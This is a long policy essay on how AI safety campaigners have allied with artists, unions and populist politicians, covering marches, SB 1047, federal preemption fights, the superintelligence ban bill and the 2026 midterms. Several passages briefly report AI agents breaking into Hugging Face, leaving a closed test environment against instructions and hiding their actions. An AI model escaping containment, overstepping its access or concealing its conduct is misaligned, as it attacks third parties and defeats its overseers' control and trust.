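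Accounts written after the London march give a rough idea of whether an ally's standing carries over. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a mother and creative worker who relies on technology for her job, took up the safety groups' demand, writing that the placards "weren't anti-technology" and that the marchers were asking for a pause. Another marcher, sayyesdono, resented hearing that demand. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained of "AI hype" from the speakers and thought "doomer" talk of transformative AI the worst basis for a popular front. This is almost the reverse of the complaint from the marcher who found the mood too generically left-wing. PauseAI UK calls job losses and autonomous weapons a stepping stone to the fear of extinction, but it gives no figure for how many people go on to share that fear.

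The organisations themselves have not moved much closer. Pull the Plug called its own march for 5 December 2026 under the same name as the joint one, "March Against the Machines". Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, data centres, stolen copyright and harm to women and minorities as grievances. The form offers climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, and does not mention extinction. Separate marches do not prove a quarrel, since Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited anyone worried about AI's effects. The people quoted from PauseAI UK's November march talked about extinction and did not mention copyright. The alliance seems to have produced a joint march, after which each group went back to its own message.

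### Which gains anyone has counted

Headcounts at marches are a poor measure of political strength, because someone who marches once may never come back. Campaigners usually care more about members, donations, contact with legislators and press coverage, but little information exists on any of these for the alliances.

PauseAI UK's account of its year gives no figure for people who joined because of the February march. The only jump in membership it gives even a rough size for is the September surge, which news about extinction set off. Donations were also slow to arrive after the march. The group spends about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global, the international body that had paid for everything, had agreed to fund it only until the end of June 2026. A progress report posted under *One year of PauseAI UK* put donations since the group's appeal at about £5,000. An open letter signed by 63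 British politicians appeared in August 2025, six months before the march, so the alliance did not produce it. Neither PauseAI UK nor Pull the Plug appears to have published a count of the calls or letters their marchers sent to legislators.

Press coverage is easier to find. PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that reported on the London march. But coverage can give readers a different message from the one the organisers chose. Financial Express put layoffs in the headline of its story on the July march in San Francisco and called the participants "AI-hating protestors", although their single demand was a conditional pause. By contrast, Yeni Şafak's report on the November march in London quoted three participants, who all warned about superintelligence or loss of control. The London march focused on a single issue, which gave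 reporters less opportunity to write about something else.

Even so, a safety group cannot control its image by choosing its allies. Transformer found that AI-generated coverage of the March protest in San Francisco showed a pink-haired woman shouting into a megaphone in front of a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS". The protest had made no alliance with workers, and its actual signs were about things like computer chips and whether company heads were honest.

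PauseAI UK may already have the data for a better answer, since it kept its sign-up page for the February march separate from Pull the Plug's. The two groups could compare how many people on each list came to a second event, gave money or wrote to their MP within six months. They could also ask new members what first worried them about AI, then ask what worries them a year later. If people who joined over copyright or jobs later name loss of control as well, those issues are a stepping stone, and the share of people who make that move would show whether the alliance is worth the friction. PauseAI UK could also track the tens of thousands who arrived in September, to see how many people stay when they join over extinction.

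## Have the alliances won legislators, and what became of the bills?

Nobody has counted how many lawmakers the marches persuaded, but vetoes and roll calls are public. Between 2024 and 2026, safety advocates fought over several American measures with actors, unions or populist politicians on their side. They won one of these fights by an enormous margin, but that victory only blocked a proposal. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

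### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote Senate Bill 1047 to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have had to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Center for AI Safety, Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported the bill. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, who argued that it could stifle innovation.

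SAG-AFTRA stayed out of the debate while the legislature was considering SB 1047, and wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in its favour only on 9 September 2024, after it had passed. On 24 September more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers published a letter supporting the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). Joseph Gordon-Levitt and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, both signed it. The signatories thanked Newsom for new laws protecting performers, reminded him that they had voted for him, and argued that the bill was "about protecting everyone". *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* described the endorsements as the first organised celebrity effort for AI rules beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

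Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, GZERO Media reported. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether people would use a system in high-risk settings, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

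The performers did get their own laws. Earlier that month, Newsom had visited SAG-AFTRA's headquarters to sign two bills that the union backed. One of them, AB 2602, requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses their digital replica, according to Digital Trends. There is no evidence of a side deal to satisfy the performers and leave out their coalition partners' demands, though the result looks like one. The union wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 before he had signed its own bills, when it still had something to lose by annoying him.

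The performers did not change the outcome, and probably could not have. Newsom's stated objections concerned which models the bill covered, a subject on which actors have no special authority. The bill already had public support and attention. A YouGov poll that month had found nearly 80% of voters nationally in favour, as Fortune (2024) reported, and Newsom had said that the bill had "created its own weather system", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He had also told the newspaper that such a decision depended on how persuasive the last caller was, and the callers opposing the bill included some of the most senior members of his own party.

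The performers don't seem to have hurt the bill either. Its opponents were already saying it would hold back technology, and Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". In a statement on the California State Senate's site, Wiener called the veto a missed opportunity but said the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety". He later got another AI law passed in California.

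### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Safety advocates wanted states to stay free to regulate frontier developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn was concerned for Tennessee's musicians, who relied on state law to protect them from AI copies of their voices while the NO FAKES Act was still a bill. Steve Bannon ran a populist campaign against the technology companies. They formed a single-demand coalition, whose members all wanted the clause deleted but did not have to agree on what should come next.

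In this case the allies were probably mostly responsible for the outcome. Leicht thought PauseAI mattered little compared with Bannon. That is one writer's opinion, but it fits the politics of a Republican Senate, where a protest group had far less influence than a former Trump strategist. If Leicht is right, safety advocates kept the state laws they cared about because other people had their own reasons to defend them.

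Senators cared less than the margin suggests. Few want to be on record defending a clause that is clearly going to lose, and a senator could vote to leave the states alone without favouring any AI rule.

Blocking a measure is much easier than passing one. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a determined opponent can usually stop or dilute it. This helped the coalition in July 2025, but it helps the industry whenever safety advocates want a law of their own.

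Despite that victory, by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

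### Preemption and its exceptions

Preemption is a federal law or order that stops US states from enforcing their own AI rules. The White House's later preemption proposals included protections for creators and children that would burden the industry little. Copyright is already federal law, so an author who objects to how a company trained its model would lose little under preemption. Rules on what a chatbot may say to a teenager don't limit how powerful a model a company may train. A senator who voted against the moratorium to protect musicians could accept such an offer in good conscience, and frontier developers would still escape state regulation.

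On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has opposed every federal move towards preemption since the December order, so its criticism was predictable. The White House wanted the lightest possible standard, so it was unlikely to offer much on catastrophic risk.

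The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold PauseAI proposed in 2024. The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would preserve states' protections for minors, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and their general laws.

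Catastrophic risk is therefore the bill's main subject, and the bill would move its regulation from the states to Washington. Child-safety campaigners would keep their states' laws, but AI safety advocates would give up the states' power to demand audits and incident reports in return for a federal rule, a good exchange only if that rule is strong. When the two sponsors circulated a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

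Officials who are not trying to please the industry propose a similar division. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which speaks for governors of both parties, asked Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave the protection of consumers, workers and children to the states, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, argues for the same split because catastrophes cross state lines. The reasoning is sound, but the split would leave safety advocates depending entirely on Congress, which has so far passed nothing.

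Fiefia seems aware of the gap. His own Utah bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also criticised the proposal to restrict state AI regulation for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

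At least one ally has publicly rejected a side deal. Megan Garcia, the bereaved mother who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, wants Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect children on social media. She told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that parents like her "don't trade lives" and would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of that act. Her refusal matters because campaigners like her would be party to the side deal that safety advocates have most reason to fear.

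After the November elections gave Democrats control of Congress, the terms improved. On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she also wants more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. If her version became law, safety advocates would no longer have to choose between state and federal rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

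Some states have scaled back their AI laws without a federal statute forcing them to. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new law removed many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

Partners who fear a side deal can ask for their demands to go into one bill, so that no one can satisfy one partner alone. In June 2025 the press reported that British ministers planned a single bill covering both copyright and AI safety, but Britain still has no such law. A single bill would have given safety advocates the help of Britain's creative industries, which are much better organised. It would also have tied safety rules to a dispute over training data that AI companies and creators were far from resolving, and it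 would have let ministers delay both safety and copyright rules with one decision.

### A ban on data centres

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban building data centres until Congress passes "comprehensive AI legislation", Understanding AI reported. At the press conference, Sanders said that AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, emotional well-being and "our very survival as human beings".

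The bill aims to turn local anger into pressure for a national law. People who live near a proposed site would get what they want at once, and AI companies would have a reason to want a law because they could not build again without one. Local campaigns clearly have force, since protests have stopped nearly $100 billion worth of data-centre projects in America, according to Mint's *The AI backlash is only getting started*. The bill's weak point is that the law need only be "comprehensive", so a future Congress could end the ban by passing a long law with almost nothing in it about loss of control.

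The bill has not become law. In September the House prepared to vote on a much narrower one, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would shield households from rises in energy costs caused by data centres. It would address one of the most common complaints about data centres but impose no requirements on the companies' models. Residents worried mainly about electricity costs could reasonably stop campaigning if it passed.

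### The Pro-Human Assembly and the superintelligence bill

The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026, six months after publishing the declaration of the same name. Nearly 300 people came, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Besides Sanders, Bannon, the actors and the union leaders, the organisers had invited Blackburn, as well as the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and a leader of the National Association of Evangelicals.

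Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power but disagreed on nearly every remedy. Sanders wanted legislation and a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. Bannon also wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate. He was willing to share a stage with people who warn of extinction, but he distanced himself from them, telling the audience, "We're not doomers."

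Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but the timing is weak evidence that the Assembly was the reason. Within the previous week or so, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace, and Sanders had held a Senate briefing on the dangers of AI. Any of these could have persuaded her.

On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The text of their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, sets out its main terms:

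- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.
- Work on advanced AI pauses until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules and a process for reviewing models.
- People who break the ban face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face a "corporate death penalty".
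- The United States seeks international agreements, and uses tools such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere else.

The bill's demands are nearly the same as the safety advocates'. The announcement does not mention copyright, wages or the environment, although Sanders had warned the Assembly that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. The supporters quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) were an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, not actors or union leaders. So the alliance with the left has given the safety field a bill built around its own demands and two well-known sponsors. Both sponsors are from the left, however, and the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

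Republican leaders had already stated their objections. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that he supported guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should police safety, because a moratorium would let China win the race. Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". A week later, the day before the bill appeared, he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In these reported remarks, neither man attacks the actors, unions or clergy at the Assembly. Johnson's objection would apply equally to a pause that only computer scientists supported.

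### The Manhattan primary

The largest electoral fight over AI took place in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future, the pro-industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

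Bores, the best-known candidate for AI safety, came second to Micah Lasher despite having nearly twice as much money behind him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that Manhattan's Democrats rejected the cause. The industry got the result it wanted, but its network, Leading the Future, lost support from funders. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that its president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a second planned donation of $25 million to the network. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October.

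Both networks drew on technology money, and critics who describe AI safety as Anthropic's lobby could point to the $15 million. A campaign funded by teachers or actors would have been harder to describe that way. Safety donors have sometimes spent against the left. In North Carolina, Public First supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly survived a primary challenge from Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. In San Francisco, Wiener's opponents for Pelosi's old seat included Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Sanders evidently did not hold the spending against the cause, since he introduced the safety field's most ambitious bill six months after the North Carolina primary.

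### The November midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Public First supported 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's original AI law. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many of these were in safe seats.

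*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The count combines the two industries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI money. The clearest case is South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

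Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to harm society more than it helps, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Casar called the result an early tremor of a larger "AI earthquake", according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

He has an interest in that reading. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* noted. Democrats would probably have gained without AI. Even if AI did help them, the backlash that moved votes was about land, power and household bills, not copyright or art. Some winners did talk about extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who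 build bunkers while warning that AI could end humanity. But he won easily in a year that favoured his party, so his speech is poor evidence that warnings of extinction win votes.

Safety advocates therefore have more allies in Congress than before, mostly because of other groups' grievances. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear "being on the wrong side of voters" more than the industry's money. That fear would make them receptive to data-centre limits first. Whether they also become receptive to audits of frontier models will depend on what advocates ask for soon after the election.

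### Whether Republican support has held

The new Democratic majorities still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future likewise advised supporters of regulation to seek "a broad coalition".

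Republican support has held on the question of who may regulate AI. Governors of both parties still defend the states' powers. Byron Donalds came out for state AI regulation even though Leading the Future had spent more than $2 million supporting him in Florida, and he won the governorship. Blackburn was on the Assembly's programme 14 months after the Senate vote.

Some Republicans are also interested in safety itself. In September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, became one of three co-chairs of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. Its founders' goal, to curb AI's dangers without giving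 up American leadership in the field, is much more limited than a ban.

The alliance has persuaded hardly any elected Republicans to support a pause. Bannon comes closest to supporting one, but he holds no office. The election may have made the task harder, because most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost. Democrats have learned that attacking the AI industry wins seats, and the more they use the issue against Republicans, the more it may look like a Democratic cause. The essay on second causes warned of this when it compared AI safety with climate change.

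Defeat could also push Republicans the other way. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, concluded that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. If other Republicans agree with her, Johnson's main argument against a moratorium will be less persuasive to his own members. Trahan may not wait for Republicans to shift. Politico reported that she could advance the rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. That would probably produce a stronger House bill, but it would still need four Republican votes to pass the Senate.

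## What do artists and unions risk by standing with AI safety advocates?

Bernie Sanders annoyed some old admirers over AI safety months before he introduced the field's bill. In late April 2026 he hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI, with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the speakers. A week later, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna spent an hour of their podcast mocking clips from the panel, in an episode titled *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats talk of extinction as a scam. Hanna found it "really disappointing" to see Sanders go deeper into "the doomer space".

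Their guest, the human-rights advocate Nathalie Maréchal, had been to a press conference that Sanders held with union leaders a few weeks earlier. She praised the speakers from the nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and car workers' unions, and thought Sanders was right too, apart from "a few doomer shibboleths". But his appearance with Tegmark dismayed her. Three people on a podcast can't show how many union members feel the same. But Hanna also leads a project called the Luddite Lab, and Hayes (2026) interviewed her about how workers can resist AI in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*. A union that asks for advice on resisting AI may well get it from someone who shares her view.

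### The charge of "criti-hype"

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Applied to AI, it means that people who warn that a product could kill everyone also advertise its power. The charge is also that such warnings distract people from what the companies are already doing. After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 letter on extinction, an article in Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers of their wages, and called these the real threat.

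In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour accepts that researchers who warn about AI mean what they say. He includes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. But Seymour thinks the fear sells AI because it gives believers a reason to build the technology before less careful people do. He sees this reasoning in the founding of OpenAI, which set out in 2015 to compete with Google's DeepMind.

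Seymour also disputes the theory behind the fear. Researchers say that a model has a "goal" when its behaviour follows a regular pattern, because the word helps them predict what it will do. He thinks they then start treating the goal as a real cause inside the machine, which could produce further goals such as avoiding shutdown. In his view, a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat. He may be right about the word, but AI agents can do harm whether or not they want anything, as when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

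Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) make the most developed academic version of the charge in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's idea of a moral panic, in which the press and the authorities exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. They argue that AI reverses this pattern, because the loudest alarm comes from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the companies that sell it. The same people ask for vast amounts of capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China.

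Luccioni and LaCroix see strikes, copyright lawsuits and campaigns against data centres as direct responses to real harms. They argue that when public debate turns to whether a future system might escape control, people stop discussing who owns the data and who gains from it. The issue then looks like an engineering problem that only insiders can solve. They cite the Hugging Face attack, where, in their view, talk of "rogue" agents made a security failure at OpenAI look like a quirk of the technology, though ordinary negligence and cybersecurity law could have dealt with it. On this account, an illustrator who warns of extinction helps the companies she is complaining about.

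Luccioni and LaCroix argue this, but they did not measure how much warnings of extinction distract people. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment counts against them, since reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. The advertising half of the charge also does not fit some companies well. A super PAC network founded partly by industry figures has spent millions against candidates who want AI safety laws, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for the attack on Altman's home. Companies would not usually oppose warnings that advertised their products. The charge fits Anthropic better, because it warns about the danger, sells the product and pays for the campaign.

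### What the partners could lose

A union has a particular reason to care whether its allies exaggerate what AI can do. *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, an article from the LPE Project, a group of left-wing legal scholars, says that corporations use the threat of replacement to make workers accept lower pay, harder work and less security. Hanna calls this use of AI "a cudgel against the working class". Some firms that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly hired them back or gave the work to gig workers. If the threat of replacement works only because people believe it, a union that endorses forecasts of superintelligence strengthens it.

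Bender and Hanna made the same complaint about a report by Sanders's Senate labour committee staff. In their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they wrote that it had relied on ChatGPT's analysis of which jobs AI could automate, and had quoted Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the consultancy McKinsey but no workers. They liked several of its recommendations, including a 32-hour week and a tax on robots, but objected that a pro-labour senator's staff had accepted employers' claims.

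Other people on the left think ignoring what employers say would be the bigger mistake. *What to Fear with AI* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, agrees with *The AI Con* that the hype is absurd and that doomers are, up to a point, the flip side of the boosters. But it argues that the people promoting AI openly intend to put millions out of work, and that this intention is worth fearing whatever the machines can do. Many unions seem to have reached the same conclusion. SAG-AFTRA bargained over synthetic performers because it expects studios to use them, so a forecast of more capable AI would hardly weaken its position. The LPE argument applies better to office and service workers whose employers may be bluffing.

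For artists, the dispute is about copyright as much as jobs. Their plagiarism complaint is strongest if models only rearrange the human work they learned from, as many critics on the left believe. Safety advocates undermine that complaint when they describe systems that reason and invent for themselves. But American courts deciding fair use also consider whether a copy harms the market for the original, and Luccioni and LaCroix mention scholars who think AI companies could lose on this ground. Market harm is easier to prove if a model is good enough to take an illustrator's commissions. An alliance with people who stress how capable AI is could therefore weaken artists' legal argument about plagiarism while strengthening their argument about market harm.

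Members of an artists' group may object simply because they dislike AI. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study of visual artists in which 99% disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. That result is far more negative than the 2025 reanalysis of 252 American artists, probably because so much depends on whom researchers ask. Authors have lost book deals and places on prize lists because someone suspected them of using AI. Artists may likewise be penalized for appearing with researchers who build the models, even researchers who want to slow down.

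Construction workers' interests conflict more directly with those of the safety field. Members of construction unions are building data centres now, and a pause on training would remove much of the reason to build them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides of the issue. The AFL-CIO represents both, so if it endorsed a halt, it would be choosing between its affiliates.

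Artists and unions may also get less of a hearing than safety experts. Safety advocates rely on people like Geoffrey Hinton to make their case, and journalists tend to defer to such figures. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which interviewers treat industry insiders with awe and label critics as sceptics. An illustrator or a call-centre worker knows things about AI that Hinton does not, such as how a manager uses it to cut a rate of pay. On a platform whose main message is extinction, that knowledge may be treated as secondary.

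### The reply from the left

The day after Seymour's essay appeared, the American socialist magazine Jacobin published a reply, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips grants that the suspicion is reasonable, because Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's Metaverse, and people have survived many predicted catastrophes, from overpopulation to a particle accelerator swallowing the Earth. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf did eventually come. He sees false alarms as a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, and thinks many critics use the word "criti-hype" to avoid doing so.

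As evidence, Phillips cites the Hugging Face attack, in which agents left a closed test environment against instructions and tried to hide what they had done. He adds that many of the people asking for precautions work outside the industry, and names the British government's AI Security Institute and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to the banking system. This is a good answer to the claim that the alarm is only marketing, but a weaker one to doubts about extinction. Bailey was talking about banks. Phillips says the institute now concentrates on catastrophic risks as well as cyberattacks, but its decision to study a danger doesn't show how likely the danger is. Phillips accepts this, and writes that a person can find extinction far-fetched and still conclude that advanced AI is far more dangerous than the sceptics admit.

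Dan Kagan-Kans disputes the technical premise. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, he traces much of the left's confidence to Bender, who argues that a model trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn what it means. That implies no improvement in the models could count against her argument. Kagan-Kans calls this a philosophical position that readers have mistaken for a measurement of what AI can do. Predicting the next word is simple, but a system that does it trillions of times in training may have to build a representation of the world to do it well. Developers have also added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers people prefer or for working through a problem correctly. He compares the phrase "just autocomplete" to an old argument against global warming, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the air.

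The position also fits awkwardly with the left's view of work. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna write that AI "is not going to replace your job" but will make it a lot worse. Kagan-Kans doubts that managers would fill jobs with something that is neither real nor able to do the work. Bender and Hanna could answer that employers often buy bad products, and that workers can still lose their jobs to a bad replacement. His stronger, political point is that if AI is a bubble, the left need only wait for it to burst. The magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that progress would stall, weeks before three companies released much better models. Workers whose leaders had relied on that prediction would have lost time for bargaining.

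Bracy, a progressive, agrees in *The Critics are Right* that the left risks losing the argument over AI unless it settles on a consistent account of the technology. Jacobin's writers do not yet share one. A week after Phillips's essay, the magazine ran *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), in which Branko Marcetic uses the charge of exaggeration to make a safety argument. Overstating what AI can do, he argues, has encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

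### Money and motives

Much of the distrust concerns money. Maréchal accused Sanders of falling for the idea that the enemy of his enemy was his friend. She said that effective altruists are quarrelling with the technology industry's right wing, and that people in Washington conclude progressives should side with the effective altruists. She added that the movement's spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks makes this conclusion attractive. Bender thought that anyone who looked at the funding would see that neither side represented most people. She also mocked effective altruists for counting 10⁵⁸ possible future people among those whose interests they defend. That argument is unlikely to appeal to union officials, whose members have rent to pay now.

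Some of Maréchal's complaint is easy to document. Money from AI safety donors went into primaries, at least once against a candidate whom Sanders had endorsed. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, part of the field's main political fundraising operation. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who finance much of the safety field, were early investors in Anthropic. An author who shared in Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement could therefore join a coalition against reckless AI, find that the company she had sued was partly funding it, and face fair questions from her colleagues.

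Careers tie the field to the companies as well, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has worried that many advocates are "too cozy" with them. These ties do not show that a warning is false, and a former employee may know things that outsiders don't. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI risk at Cambridge, told Kagan-Kans that when chief executives say their technology might destroy the world and then build it, newcomers conclude that they are either psychopaths or insincere. He has spent years discussing advanced AI with left-leaning academics, who he says regularly call him a useful idiot for Big Tech.

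Artists and unions that stand with AI safety advocates can come under the same suspicion. Humans First, for which Alex McCoy tries to win over the left, held a national day of protest against data centres. In The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, a writer hostile to the safety field claims that effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded the group, put conservatives in front of it and still control it. By the writer's account, the columnist Virginia Heffernan replied in The New Republic that effective altruists had fostered the group and then handed it over to conservatives, and she saw nothing deceitful in that. The accounts differ on who runs Humans First today, which matters more than who started it. Under either account, residents who protested against a data centre may have to explain that they came on their own initiative.

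Journalists get the label too. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, a reply to Kagan-Kans, introduced Transformer as an "effective altruist AI newsletter". Readers who distrust effective altruism could stop there without considering Kagan-Kans's argument about language models.

### How partners keep their distance

Groups can work with AI safety advocates without sharing their beliefs. Steve Bannon told the Future of Life Institute's conference, "We're not doomers", and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute did not mention superintelligence in the statement it attached to the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, by contrast, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so some performers are willing to endorse its demand. Other potential partners have stayed out, such as the human-rights advocates who preferred being called neo-Luddites to joining the AI safety field.

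A union or artists' group that believes the safety warning has a reason to stay in the alliance until somebody acts on it, but one that thinks the warning is hype gains only help with its own demand. Once that demand is met, the alliance loses most of its value to the group, while members keep asking awkward questions about it. The performers whose letter backed SB 1047 are a partial exception, since Governor Newsom had already signed their union's own bills by then. But signing the letter took very little sacrifice. Nobody has yet asked a union to strike, or give up a good contract, over a risk that many of its members doubt.

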